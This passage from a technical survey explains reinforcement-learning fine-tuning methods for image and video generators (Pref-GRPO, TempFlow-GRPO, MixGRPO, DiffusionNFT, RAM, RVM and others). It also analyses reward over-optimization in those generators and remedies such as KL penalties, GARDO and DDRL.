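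Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences in reward. If the four rewards are 0.501, 0.502, 0.503 and 0.504, the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The images scored almost the same, yet training weights their differences as heavily as when the rewards ran from 0.2 to 0.8. This is a problem if the small gaps are noise or reflect a quirk of the scorer.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" and blame it for much of the reward hacking in GRPO. Their method, like Swap-Pair, has a vision-language model compare every pair of images in a group. An image's reward is its win rate, the share of other images it beats. They argue that comparing two similar images is more reliable than scoring each one, and that win rates spread across the whole range from 0 to 1.

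However, the method still divides by the standard deviation. If the judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which again give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, however similar the images are. Win rates do limit the effect of one unusual score. Rewards of 0.501, 0.502, 0.503 and 0.510 would give the top image an advantage of 1.70, while win rates give it 1.34. But if the judge's choices between near-identical images are mostly noise, win rates magnify that noise too.

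The experiments separate the effect of win rates from that of a better judge. The team trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with different rewards and tested it on GenEval and on UniGenBench, their own set of 600 prompts with a checklist for each:

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
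| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons (Pref-GRPO) | 69.5 | 70.5 |

On UniGenBench, Pref-GRPO beat training on UnifiedReward scores by 5.8 points. Most of this gain in following prompts seems to come from switching to a judge that looks at two images together, because converting the same scores to win rates added only 0.7 points. Win rates may still be the main stabilizing factor, as Wang and colleagues believe, because the conversion alone greatly reduced a drift towards dark images.

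Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the UniGenBench checklists, and its marks matched the human majority on 83% of a 400-item sample. Pref-GRPO was fairly robust to errors in the judge's verdicts, scoring 67.9 when the team reversed 10% of them at random.

The comparisons increased the time needed to compute rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step for groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds for groups of sixteen. The number of requests implies that the judge saw each pair only once. Showing each pair in both orders, as Swap-Pair does, would double the requests.

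### Which step earned the reward?

The scorer gives one number for the whole image, and Flow-GRPO applies the same advantage to every denoising step. If an image has an excellent layout and a badly drawn hand, the early steps that set the layout and the late steps that drew the hand are reinforced or discouraged equally. Over enough images these errors average out, since good layouts will also appear with good hands, but learning is slower.

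To see which steps matter, He, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TempFlow-GRPO*, made a single step random, kept the rest deterministic, and measured how much PickScore varied, using 200 prompts with 24 images each. PickScore varied most when the random step was among the first few, and the variation was close to zero when it was among the last few. This suggests giving early steps more weight, but ordinary Flow-GRPO does the opposite. With equal step sizes, its formula gives the network's prediction at t = 0.1, when the image is nearly finished, nine times as much weight as its prediction at t = 0.9.

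TempFlow-GRPO turns the measurement into a training method. The sampler runs without randomness up to a chosen step, branches into several versions by adding different noise there, and finishes each version without randomness. Any difference between the final scores must come from that step, so the ordinary scorer can rate the step using finished images instead of half-denoised ones. The method also multiplies each step's term by that step's noise level, which cancels the imbalance between early and late steps. In the paper's tests, PickScore rose faster with TempFlow-GRPO than with Flow-GRPO for the same computing time.

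*MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler remedy that also saves time. It makes only four consecutive denoising steps out of 25 random, and trains only on those. This four-step window starts at the noisiest steps and moves one step towards the finished image after every 25 rounds of training, so the generator learns layout before detail. A training round on FLUX took about 150 seconds, compared with 291 for DanceGRPO, which trained on 14 of the 25 steps.

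MixGRPO also produced better results. When both methods trained only on HPSv2.1 scores, the ImageReward score, which neither had trained on, rose from 1.09 for the original model to 1.14 with DanceGRPO and 1.40 with MixGRPO. Cutting DanceGRPO to four steps saved as much time but lowered its scores. In a test with several rewards, keeping MixGRPO's window fixed on the earliest steps did almost as well on ImageReward as moving it (1.58 against 1.63), so most of the benefit does seem to come from the early steps. In DanceGRPO's own experiments, the first 30% of the steps also mattered most, but training on them alone did worse than training on all of them.

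On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium the differences were smaller. MixGRPO reached an ImageReward of 1.49, Flow-GRPO 1.46 and an online version of DPO 1.50, although online DPO did clearly worse on the other two scorers. So MixGRPO's main advantage over Flow-GRPO is speed. Methods that train on the velocity directly, such as DiffusionNFT, could speed up training more because they don't use step probabilities.

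### Generators that produce tokens

Some image generators do not need these workarounds. Janus-Pro, for example, is autoregressive. It produces an image as a sequence of discrete tokens, and the sequence has an exact probability, as a text reply does. Sampling is already random, so GRPO can compare a group of images and adjust the probability of each token without changing the sampler.

*Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025) lists several systems that do this. SimpleAR combines GRPO with supervised fine-tuning to improve image quality and how closely images match the prompt. T2I-R1 also has the model reason about the prompt, and trains the reasoning and image tokens together with one GRPO objective. A diffusion model can't do this on its own because it has no text output to train.

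Unlike words, image tokens stand for pieces of a continuous picture. According to *Learning What to Trust* (2025), this can lead to contradictory gradients and unstable randomness in the model's choices during GRPO training, problems that a method called STAGE tries to reduce. The credit problem also remains, because the scorer rates only the complete image and every token gets the same advantage. Exact probabilities also don't protect against a flawed reward.

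## Can a generator be trained on rewards without estimating probabilities?

Flow-GRPO makes its sampler random only so that each denoising step has a probability that training can adjust. Training can avoid probabilities in two ways. The first differentiates the scorer and backpropagates its gradient through the image into the generator. The second scores finished images, adds fresh noise to them, and uses the scores as weights in the standard velocity regression.

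### Sending the gradient back through the image

A scorer such as ImageReward is a neural network, so a program can compute its gradient, which is how the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. This gradient shows how to change each pixel to raise the score, while a policy gradient uses only the score itself. Language models can't use a scorer's gradient directly because words are discrete.

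ReFL, which *ImageReward* introduced along with its scorer, works this way, as do DRaFT and AlignProp, all from 2023. The gradient in these methods passes through either the whole chain of denoising steps or only part of it (Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*).

Training through the whole chain takes a lot of memory because the program must store the network's intermediate results for every step. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ouyang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual remedies: training only a small set of added weights (LoRA), recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, and cutting the chain short.

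A long chain can also make the gradient unstable. Over 40 steps, a gradient multiplied by 1.1 at each step grows 45-fold, while one multiplied by 0.9 shrinks to 1.5% of its size. According to *DiffusionNFT*, memory use and exploding gradients limit these methods to the late, low-noise steps. Those steps mostly add detail, so the gradient is poorly suited to fixing a wrong layout.

The reward must also be differentiable, which rules out an object detector's count. A tiny change to the pixels of an image with three dogs leaves the count at three, so the gradient is zero. The lettering test and any judge that returns only a verdict are ruled out for the same reason.

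When the reward's gradient is available, training on it raises the score quickly but doesn't always make the images better. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on an aesthetics predictor. ReFL and DRaFT reached higher aesthetic scores than DDPO, but their images followed the prompt much less closely and became less varied.

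Their own method, SQDF, adds a KL penalty and avoids the long chain. It takes one denoising step, uses a separate fast model to estimate the finished image, and differentiates the score of that estimate. It also gives early steps less weight, partly because estimates of the finished image are least reliable there. TempFlow-GRPO's correction does the opposite.

### What adjoint matching corrects

Plain backpropagation maximizes the score without penalizing departures from the reference model. Adding a KL penalty at each step helps, but it does not generally produce the ideal distribution. Suppose half of all starting noises lead to dogs on grass and half to dogs on sand, and the scorer rates grass higher. The ideal distribution contains more grass than sand. But training can't change how often the sampler draws each starting noise, and the penalty discourages turning a "sand" noise into a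 grass picture. The trained model therefore generates sand more often than the ideal distribution would.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues solved this problem in 2025 with adjoint matching. In this method, the sampler adds enough randomness during training that the finished image does not depend on the starting noise. For flow-matching models, this requires a noise strength of σ_t = √(2t / (1 − t)), which grows without limit as the image approaches pure noise.

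The program stores each path and computes the reward's gradient at the finished image. It then works backwards along the path to find A_t, the direction in which changing the noisy sample at time t would most improve the expected reward minus the cost of later corrections. The network learns by squared error to predict

v_ref − (σ_t² / 2) A_t,

the reference velocity plus a correction. (The minus sign is there because sampling subtracts the velocity.) In theory, training is finished when every prediction matches its target, and the generator then produces exactly the ideal distribution.

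Adjoint matching still needs a differentiable reward and long, noisy sampling runs. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) adds that the backward calculation is computationally demanding for large models, and that requiring the ideal distribution may be too restrictive in practice.

### Learning from good and bad images

*DiffusionNFT* needs only the scores. An older copy of the generator makes a group of images for each prompt, using any sampler, and the program keeps the finished images without their paths. It converts each image's score, relative to the group's average, to a number r between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average image. The program then mixes each image with fresh noise, as in ordinary training, and minimizes

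r ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) ‖v⁻ − v‖²,

where v = ε − x_0 is the usual target and the two branches are

v⁺ = (1 − β) v_old + β v_θ,

v⁻ = (1 + β) v_old − β v_θ.

Here v_old is the older copy's prediction and v_θ is the current model's. (This β sets the strength of the update and is not the price of the KL penalty.)

With β = 1, the positive branch is the current prediction, and the negative branch is the current prediction reflected across the old one. If the old prediction is −0.9 and the current one is −1.0, the negative branch is −0.8. For a bad image with a target of −1.2, the loss falls when the negative branch moves down towards −1.2, which moves the current prediction up, away from the target. The model thus learns to avoid bad images, while both terms of the loss remain squares that can't fall below zero.

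Without the negative branch, rewards collapsed almost immediately, whereas training on good outputs alone is a strong baseline for language models. The older copy has to change slowly, as a moving average of the current model. When the team replaced it with the current model after every round, rewards rose quickly and then collapsed.

The team trained and tested without classifier-free guidance, which they regard as a similar contrast, between predictions with and without the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 24% on GenEval without guidance and 63% with it. DiffusionNFT raised the score to 98% without guidance in about 1,000 rounds, so more than half of the increase only made up for the missing guidance. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the method to generators that predict an average velocity over a longer stretch.

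### Two simpler versions of the update

*Advantage Weighted Matching* (AWM; Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the ordinary squared error ‖v_θ − v‖² by the image's advantage instead of using branches. The model therefore learns to reproduce good images and avoid bad ones.

Xue and colleagues also attribute Flow-GRPO's slow learning to noise in its training targets. For a pixel whose predicted velocity is −1.2 halfway through denoising, a Flow-GRPO step of 0.1 with the earlier settings draws the next value with a standard deviation of 0.22. If the image scores well, the update moves the prediction towards the velocity that would have led to that draw. Across draws, these velocities scatter around −1.2 with a standard deviation of about 1.8. They prove that, in an idealized setting, such targets have the same average as targets based on the finished image but vary more. On Stable Diffusion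 3.5 Medium, AWM matched Flow-GRPO's lettering with 19 times less computation and its PickScore with 35 times less.

Reinforce Adjoint Matching (RAM), by Bergmeister and colleagues, starts from the theory of adjoint matching but removes the reward gradient. In the ideal solution, finished images have new probabilities, but the way noise turns a given image into a noisy one stays the same. RAM can therefore add noise to finished images instead of storing paths, and it uses each image with eight different noise draws. With A as the advantage, the network learns to predict

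v_ref + A (v − v_θ),

where the program treats the v_θ in the target as a constant. RAM reached 97% on GenEval in 270 steps, whereas Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 steps to reach 95%, at about the same cost per step. In the same experiments, AWM reached only 83%, compared with 98% in its own paper. Bergmeister and colleagues attribute their lower AWM results to using 48 prompts per step instead of 72, so rankings of these methods depend heavily on the settings.

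### One regression with an anchor

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, show that DiffusionNFT, AWM and RAM are all versions of a single loss, which they call reward-based velocity matching (RVM):

½ [ a ‖v_θ − v‖² + b ‖v_θ − v_anchor‖² ].

The weight a is positive for good images and negative for bad ones. The anchor is another model's prediction for the same noisy image, and b sets how strongly training keeps the current model's prediction close to it.

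| Method | Reward weight a | Anchor | Anchor weight b |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT | 2r − 1 | Moving average of the generator | β − a |
| AWM | Advantage | Reference model | Constant |
| RAM | Advantage | Reference model | 1 |
| RVM | Advantage | Any model, or none | Free choice |

For DiffusionNFT, expanding the squares gives the same loss up to scaling and a constant. For AWM and RAM, the updates are the same when the current model generates the images.

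The pixel from the first flow-matching example shows how one update works. Its clean value is 0.8, and at t = 0.25 its noisy value is 0.5 and its target velocity is −1.2. Suppose the current model predicts −1.0, the reference model predicts −0.9, and b = 1, as in RAM. The gradient is a (v_θ − v) + b (v_θ − v_anchor), and the update subtracts a tenth of it from the current model's prediction.

| | Good image (a = 1) | Bad image (a = −1) |
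|---|---|---|
| Reward part of the gradient | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anchor part | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| New velocity | −1.01 | −0.97 |
| Implied clean pixel (0.75 before) | 0.7525 | 0.7425 |

For the good image, the implied pixel moves towards 0.8, but the anchor halves the change. For the bad image, it moves away from 0.8, and the anchor adds to the change because the reference prediction lies in the same direction. A real update changes the network's weights, so it also affects predictions for other pixels and images.

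### How much of the gain replaces guidance?

Choi and colleagues compared several methods on Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a small text-to-video model. They used VBench, an automatic benchmark whose overall score weights video quality four times as heavily as the match to the prompt (the semantic score).

| Model | Quality | Semantic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, without guidance | 78.59 | 65.73 | 76.02 |
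| Untrained, with guidance | 83.72 | 80.64 | 83.10 |
| Flow-GRPO | 78.67 | 64.87 | 75.91 |
| DanceGRPO | 82.81 | 66.06 | 79.46 |
| RAM | 83.35 | 76.33 | 81.95 |
| DiffusionNFT | 84.37 | 77.28 | 82.95 |
| RVM | 86.09 | 76.28 | 84.13 |

The DanceGRPO figures come from an earlier paper that used guidance and 50 random denoising steps, so they are not directly comparable. Flow-GRPO made almost no difference to the untrained model, but it has produced strong results on images, so this run may have trained badly.

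RVM, which generates without guidance, scored 8.1 points higher on VBench than the untrained model without guidance. Guidance alone adds 7.1 points to the untrained model's score, so RVM leads the untrained model with guidance by only 1.0 point. DiffusionNFT and RAM score slightly below that guided model. RVM's lead also depends on how VBench weights quality and semantics. If the two counted equally, the untrained model with guidance would win by 82.2 to 81.2. RVM's reward included a direct measure of motion, which is part of the quality score.

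Training did raise scores more than guidance did on SkyReels-I2V, a model that animates a given image. The untrained model scored 82.12 with guidance, while DiffusionNFT scored 86.16, RVM 86.27 and RAM 86.61. RVM has no consistent lead over the other two methods, and all of these scores come from automatic metrics.

Replacing guidance is still useful because guidance runs the network twice at every step. On Wan2.1, RVM scored 83.69 with five denoising steps, slightly more than the guided model scored with sixteen, and used roughly a sixth of the computation. With five steps, the guided model scored 73.62, though a different choice of steps might have raised its score.

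The RVM run on Wan2.1 took about 525 GPU-hours for 90 rounds of 256 videos. For DanceGRPO, Choi and colleagues measured the time for sampling, scoring and updating, then extrapolated to 220 rounds of 512 videos, which gave about 6,171 GPU-hours. This total is nearly twelve times as high, partly because it covers almost five times as many videos. DanceGRPO also takes about 2.5 times as long per video, because it needs more network evaluations to generate each one and updates the model at more noise levels. These estimates don't show how long each method would take to reach the same quality.

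### Which distribution does training lead to?

Under the KL penalty, the ideal distribution multiplies each image's reference probability by exp(r/β), where β is again the weight of the penalty. RAM only approximates this distribution. It leaves out part of the correction in adjoint matching because estimating that part for images is too noisy or takes too much computation. Bergmeister and colleagues show that RAM's solution agrees with the ideal to first order in the reward, so the approximation is close when the reward has a small effect and can get worse as the effect grows.

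DiffusionNFT's anchor moves with training, so the method has no fixed link to the original generator. Suppose a simpler method reproduced only the good share of the images in each round, multiplying each image's probability by r. If r stayed at 0.6 for one image and 0.4 for another, the first image's probability relative to the second's would grow by a factor of 1.5 per round, or about 3,300 over 20 rounds. How far such a method moves from the original generator therefore depends on when training stops.

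RVM can reach the ideal distribution in theory. With no anchor and a weight of exp(λr) on each image, the regression is equivalent to training on images drawn from the ideal distribution, with λ in place of 1/β. For example, if λ = 1, two images with rewards of 1.2 and 0.4 get weights of 3.32 and 1.49, which is the same ratio of 2.2 that the KL formula gives. The reference here is whichever model generated the images, so the target also changes over repeated rounds.

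The Wan2.1 run used no anchor either, but its weights were centred on zero, so this result does not apply to it. When the negative weights outweigh the positive ones, the loss has no minimum, and the model can keep lowering it by moving further from the bad images. Small updates and a fixed number of rounds limited how far the model could move.

### Does reward guidance reach the ideal distribution?

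Reward guidance corrects the generator's velocity during sampling without changing its weights. The exact correction depends on the average of exp(r/β) over all finished images that could come from the current noisy sample. Calculating that average takes too much compute, so practical methods estimate it from a few possible images, often just one.

In *Are we really tilting?*, Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) work out what this shortcut does in a simple case, where the outputs follow a bell curve and the reward falls with the squared distance from a best point. If the reward strength times the variance is 1, the ideal distribution moves the mean 67% of the way to the best point and keeps 33% of the variance. Guidance based on one possible image moves the mean 108% of the way, past the best point, and keeps only 14% of the variance. Using more images reduces the error very slowly. Weakening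 the reward during the early steps works better. It takes no extra computation and gives exactly the ideal distribution when the bell curve has the same width in every direction.

Guidance has a different problem when good and bad outputs form separate clusters. Suppose two clusters are equally common, and every output in one has a reward 2 points higher than every output in the other. With λ = 1, the ideal distribution has 88% of outputs in the better cluster. But the reward is constant within each cluster, so its gradient is zero and guidance leaves the split at 50%. Generating three outputs and keeping the best puts 87.5% in the better cluster, which is close to the ideal, while keeping the best of five puts 97% there, which is too many.

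Dandapanthula and Boffi report that these findings also hold for image generation with FLUX.1. They analyze guidance during sampling, not fine-tuning. But SQDF also scores a single estimate of the finished image during training, so it may have some of the same bias.

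## What goes wrong when a generator is optimized too hard against its reward?

A method that reached the ideal distribution exactly would still reproduce the reward's mistakes. Suppose 1% of a generator's images contain a glitch, and the scorer mistakenly gives those images a reward of 1 and all others 0. With β = 1, the ideal trained model puts the glitch in 2.7% of its images. The share rises to 60% with β = 0.2 and 99.6% with β = 0.1, so the average reward increases while the images get worse.

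Reward over-optimization is training a generator past the point where a rising reward still means better output. Most papers on image generators call this reward hacking. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition. It calls a reward hackable if some generator that maximizes it is worse, by the true standard, than the generator before training. An over-optimized generator can therefore still be better than the original.

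### How the scores come apart

At first, the trained score and independent measures of quality usually rise together. Later the trained score keeps rising while the others stall and then fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows this in a language model trained on medical questions with a rubric reward. The held-out score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was below that peak at step 600, by which point the trained score had climbed to 72%. The paper credits Gao and colleagues with establishing this pattern for learned reward models.

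In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained Cosmos2.5, NVIDIA's video generator, for 256 rounds on the average of VideoAlign's three scores. Training with DanceGRPO or Flow-GRPO raised the reward above the original model's, but in double-blind comparisons people preferred the original model's videos. DanceGRPO's videos were garish and over-stylized, and Flow-GRPO's were blurry and jittery.

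Few teams can afford human votes at every checkpoint, so most track a scorer they left out of training. This works only if the two scorers have different weaknesses, but many scorers learned from similar data. Ye and colleagues suggest other warning signs. In their runs, the outputs were mostly hacked once the model's ordinary denoising loss had risen by more than 10%. They also found a steep jump in reward or a sharp drop in its spread suspicious, but they don't consider any of these signs a reliable detector.

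### One generator, four rewards

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of different rewards by training the one-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro four times, for about 3,000 steps each. The rewards were HPSv2; Grounding DINO, an object detector; a vision-language model fine-tuned to check whether an image matches its prompt; and HPSv2 combined with Grounding DINO. Janus-Pro generates tokens with exact probabilities, so the approximations that diffusion models need can't explain the results.

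| Training reward | Effect on other scores | Typical look |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Aesthetics rose, object detection and prompt match fell | Vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colours |
| Grounding DINO | Preference, aesthetics and image quality fell | Simple scenes centred on the named objects |
| Prompt-match model | Preference, aesthetics and image quality fell | Simple scenes centred on the named objects |
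| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | Steadier, moderate gains | Still oversaturated |

Scores from PickScore, UnifiedReward and a third general scorer did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. The team plotted only the first 1,200 steps of the HPSv2 run because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards.

All four versions also drew distorted objects, such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether existing scorers detect such faults, Hong and colleagues built 202 pairs of images. The two images in each pair share a prompt, and only one has visible artifacts. A tie counts as half a correct answer, so random scoring would average 50%.

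| Scorer | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetics predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Prompt-match model | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |

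Grounding DINO and the prompt-match model gave both images the same score on more than 70% of pairs, probably because both images contain the requested objects. When their scores differed, they were right about three times in four. A tie neither discourages nor encourages the generator to produce the artifact. MANIQA and the aesthetics predictor are worse for training because they gave the faulty image the higher score more often than not.

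### Extra people, anime and blurred storefronts

Optimizing against other kinds of reward causes different problems. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a latent reward model, which scores the compressed encoding that the generator works in without decoding it into pixels. In one type of training, it used half as much peak memory as HPSv3. When they used it to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a fast version of Flow-GRPO, the reward and the held-out PickScore rose together at first, but PickScore later stalled or fell.

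By step 780, the generator was adding people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any and drifting towards anime when the prompt didn't specify a realistic style. The team had noticed that the reward model tends to give higher scores to images with people. They also warn that a latent scorer may miss faults that show up only in the pixels.

He, Ye and colleagues found similar damage with a reward that checks lettering. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO to write the requested words. The trained model produced legible signs, but the storefronts were noisy and the backgrounds blurred, because the reward accurately scored the words and measured nothing else. The table shows this experiment (600 steps) and a similar one with GenEval as the reward (2,000 steps). Neither reward included PickScore or HPSv3.

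| Training | Lettering | PickScore | HPSv3 | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 |
| No KL penalty, no division by standard deviation | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty, no division by standard deviation | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 |
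| GARDO (selective KL penalty) | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 |

Without a KL penalty, the trained scores rose by more than 30 points, and both held-out scores fell below those of the original model.

### Why does it happen?

One explanation is that training moves the generator's outputs away from the images the reward model learned from. *CoRe* (Su, Han et al., 2026) tracked this in the video generator Wan2.1, using a fixed latent reward model. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while an automatic measure of image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2 and the amount of motion fell by more than half. By step 500, the reward model scored generated videos at 0.753 on average and real ones at 0.554. The generated videos had also clustered in a region of the reward model's feature space where nearly everything scored high.

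Bias in the original data can add to the problem. *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (2025) cites this bias as the reason generators easily exploit HPSv2.1. But unfamiliar images can't fully explain the problem, since the lettering reward failed even where it read the text correctly.

Hong and colleagues emphasize that the scorers are insensitive to local structure, and their 202 pairs support this. But that insensitivity alone doesn't explain why a generator would learn to distort a tennis racket. Training probably changes many features of an image at once, and a scorer that can't detect the harmful changes doesn't penalize them.

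Methods such as ReFL and DRaFT may also make hacking easier because they use the scorer's own gradient, a hypothesis that Hong and colleagues cite from an earlier paper. Hacking happened quickly in Su and colleagues' setup, where the gradient reaches the generator through a single denoising step. Without the ordinary flow-matching loss to restrain the generator, videos blurred by about training step 15, developed grid patterns by step 24 and collapsed by step 100.

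But reward hacking doesn't require the reward model's gradient. Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO and Hong and colleagues' training of Janus-Pro use only the reward scores, and all three produced hacked outputs. Direct gradients may mainly make hacking happen sooner.

GRPO also contributes to the damage by dividing by the standard deviation, which magnifies tiny score differences. In the table above, removing this division recovered about 40% of the PickScore lost in the lettering run, but only 13% of the lost HPSv3 score. In the GenEval run, it recovered 29% of the lost PickScore and 6% of the lost HPSv3 score. Magnified noise explains some of the damage in these runs, but probably not most of it.

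Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, go further than removing the division. They raise each reward's distance from the group average to a power greater than one, which shrinks small differences relative to large ones. With a power of 2, distances of 0.03 and 0.01 are weighted 9 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. A separate division across the whole batch keeps the overall scale steady.

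They trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore, a measure of how well an image matches its prompt. The trained model scored 0.67 on GenEval, compared with 0.54 after DanceGRPO training on the same rewards. On the much smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4, the scores were 0.53 and 0.51. GenEval uses an object detector, so it is a reasonably independent check on these two rewards.

Language models show the same rise and fall, with some differences. He, Ye and colleagues point out that programs can check many language tasks but few visual ones. Su and colleagues argue that hacking is faster with a latent reward, which a generator can raise through many tiny continuous changes. However, they did not run a language model under matching conditions.

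### Does a KL penalty prevent it?

Training without any penalty can fail badly. *PRDP* (2024) describes a long DDPO run on 45 animal names with an aesthetics predictor as the reward. The predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, and the generator ended up producing similar images for every animal.

A KL penalty helps in the GARDO table, where both held-out scores stayed slightly above the original model's. But the penalized runs also reached lower trained scores than the unpenalized ones, 0.86 instead of 0.92 for lettering and 0.81 instead of 0.94 for GenEval. They may have avoided the damage only because they had gained less reward, so a fair test would compare runs that have reached the same reward.

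Such comparisons have given conflicting results. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that hacking was similar with and without the penalty once the rewards were comparable, so the penalty mostly changed how long the hacking took. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, however, the penalized model kept nearly all of its image quality and eventually reached the same 95% on GenEval as the unpenalized model.

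Ye and colleagues give one reason the penalty can fail. The usual KL penalty compares the trained and reference models on noisy samples from the trained model. As training moves these samples into regions the reference model rarely saw, the reference model's predictions become unreliable, and so does the penalty. Small differences at each denoising step can also add up to a large shift. When they trained with a strong penalty (β = 0.1), the measured divergence levelled off, but noisy textures still appeared in the videos later on.

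Another weakness, already seen in DPOK, is that a penalty on the denoising steps can punish changes that don't affect the finished images. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a second penalty that compares the finished images with the original model's. In two of their comparisons with RAM at matched reward, this lengthened training by 1% and 7%. The main benefit they report is more varied images.

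The strength of the penalty also has to be tuned, and the best value can differ between models. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), SDXL produced good images at a strength of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at 10 and did best at 0.1. Each setting took a separate run of 32 GPU-hours.

### Penalizing only suspicious images

GARDO applies the KL penalty only where the reward looks untrustworthy. For each image it computes

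suspicion = win rate under the trained reward − average win rate under two other scorers,

where the win rate is the share of other images in the batch that the image beats. The other scorers are an aesthetics predictor and ImageReward. An image that beats 90% of the batch on lettering, but only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward, has a suspicion of 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65. Only the most suspicious images, about 10% of the total, incur the penalty.

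GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current generator whenever the divergence passes a threshold, or after a set number of steps. The penalty therefore limits how fast the generator drifts but not how far it ends up from the original. GARDO also gives more weight to good images that differ from the others in their group.

On the lettering task, GARDO and the run with no KL penalty and no division by standard deviation both reached a reward of 0.92, but GARDO's HPSv3 score was 9.75, compared with 8.32 for the other run. This suggests that GARDO reduces the damage rather than just delaying it. Some damage remained in the GenEval run, where HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 9.27.

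He, Ye and colleagues also list the aesthetics predictor and ImageReward among their "unseen" measures. Neither was part of the reward, but training used both to choose which images to penalize, so PickScore and HPSv3 are better evidence. These two are also learned scorers, not human judgements.

GARDO also lets the generator learn to do things the original model could rarely do. After training on prompts for one to nine objects, it drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 1% for the original model. Ordinary GRPO reached 28% with no penalty, 27% with a weak penalty and 9% with a stronger one. GARDO's two extra scorers add little computation for images, but He, Ye and colleagues leave open whether the method will scale to video.

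### Anchoring the generator to data

DDRL, the method that Ye and colleagues propose, measures drift on a fixed set of images or videos instead of the generator's own samples. For each denoising step it minimizes

‖ε_θ(x̃_t) − ε‖² − A log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t).

The first term is the ordinary denoising error on x̃_t, a noisy version of an item from the dataset. The second is the usual reinforcement-learning term for a sample from the generator, where A is the sample's advantage. If the generator gets worse at denoising realistic videos, the first term grows, no matter how the generator's own samples have changed. In theory, training produces the data distribution with each item's probability multiplied by exp(r/β). The practical version simplifies the reward term, so this guarantee holds only approximately.

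The team compared DDRL with the alternatives in about 9,600 double-blind votes by 15 researchers. Cosmos2.5 generated the videos from text or a starting image. To make the comparison fair, the team stopped all training after 128 rounds and spent more than 15% of its computation tuning the alternatives. The table shows the share of votes DDRL won minus the share it lost, in percentage points.

| Model size, reward and input | Lead over original | Lead over DanceGRPO | Lead over Flow-GRPO |
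|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, VideoAlign, text | 22.9 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| 2B, VideoAlign, image | 4.2 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| 2B, VBench, text | 8.9 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| 2B, VBench, image | 15.7 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| 14B, VideoAlign, text | 8.4 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 14B, VideoAlign, image | 12.5 | 5.9 | 11.6 |
| 14B, VBench, text | 4.5 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| 14B, VBench, image | 4.5 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

A four-point lead in a single comparison could easily be chance, since each had about 400 votes if the votes were spread evenly, but DDRL led in all 24. On the smaller model, DanceGRPO had a higher reward than DDRL in every setting and still lost the vote, which is direct evidence that its extra reward didn't reflect better videos.

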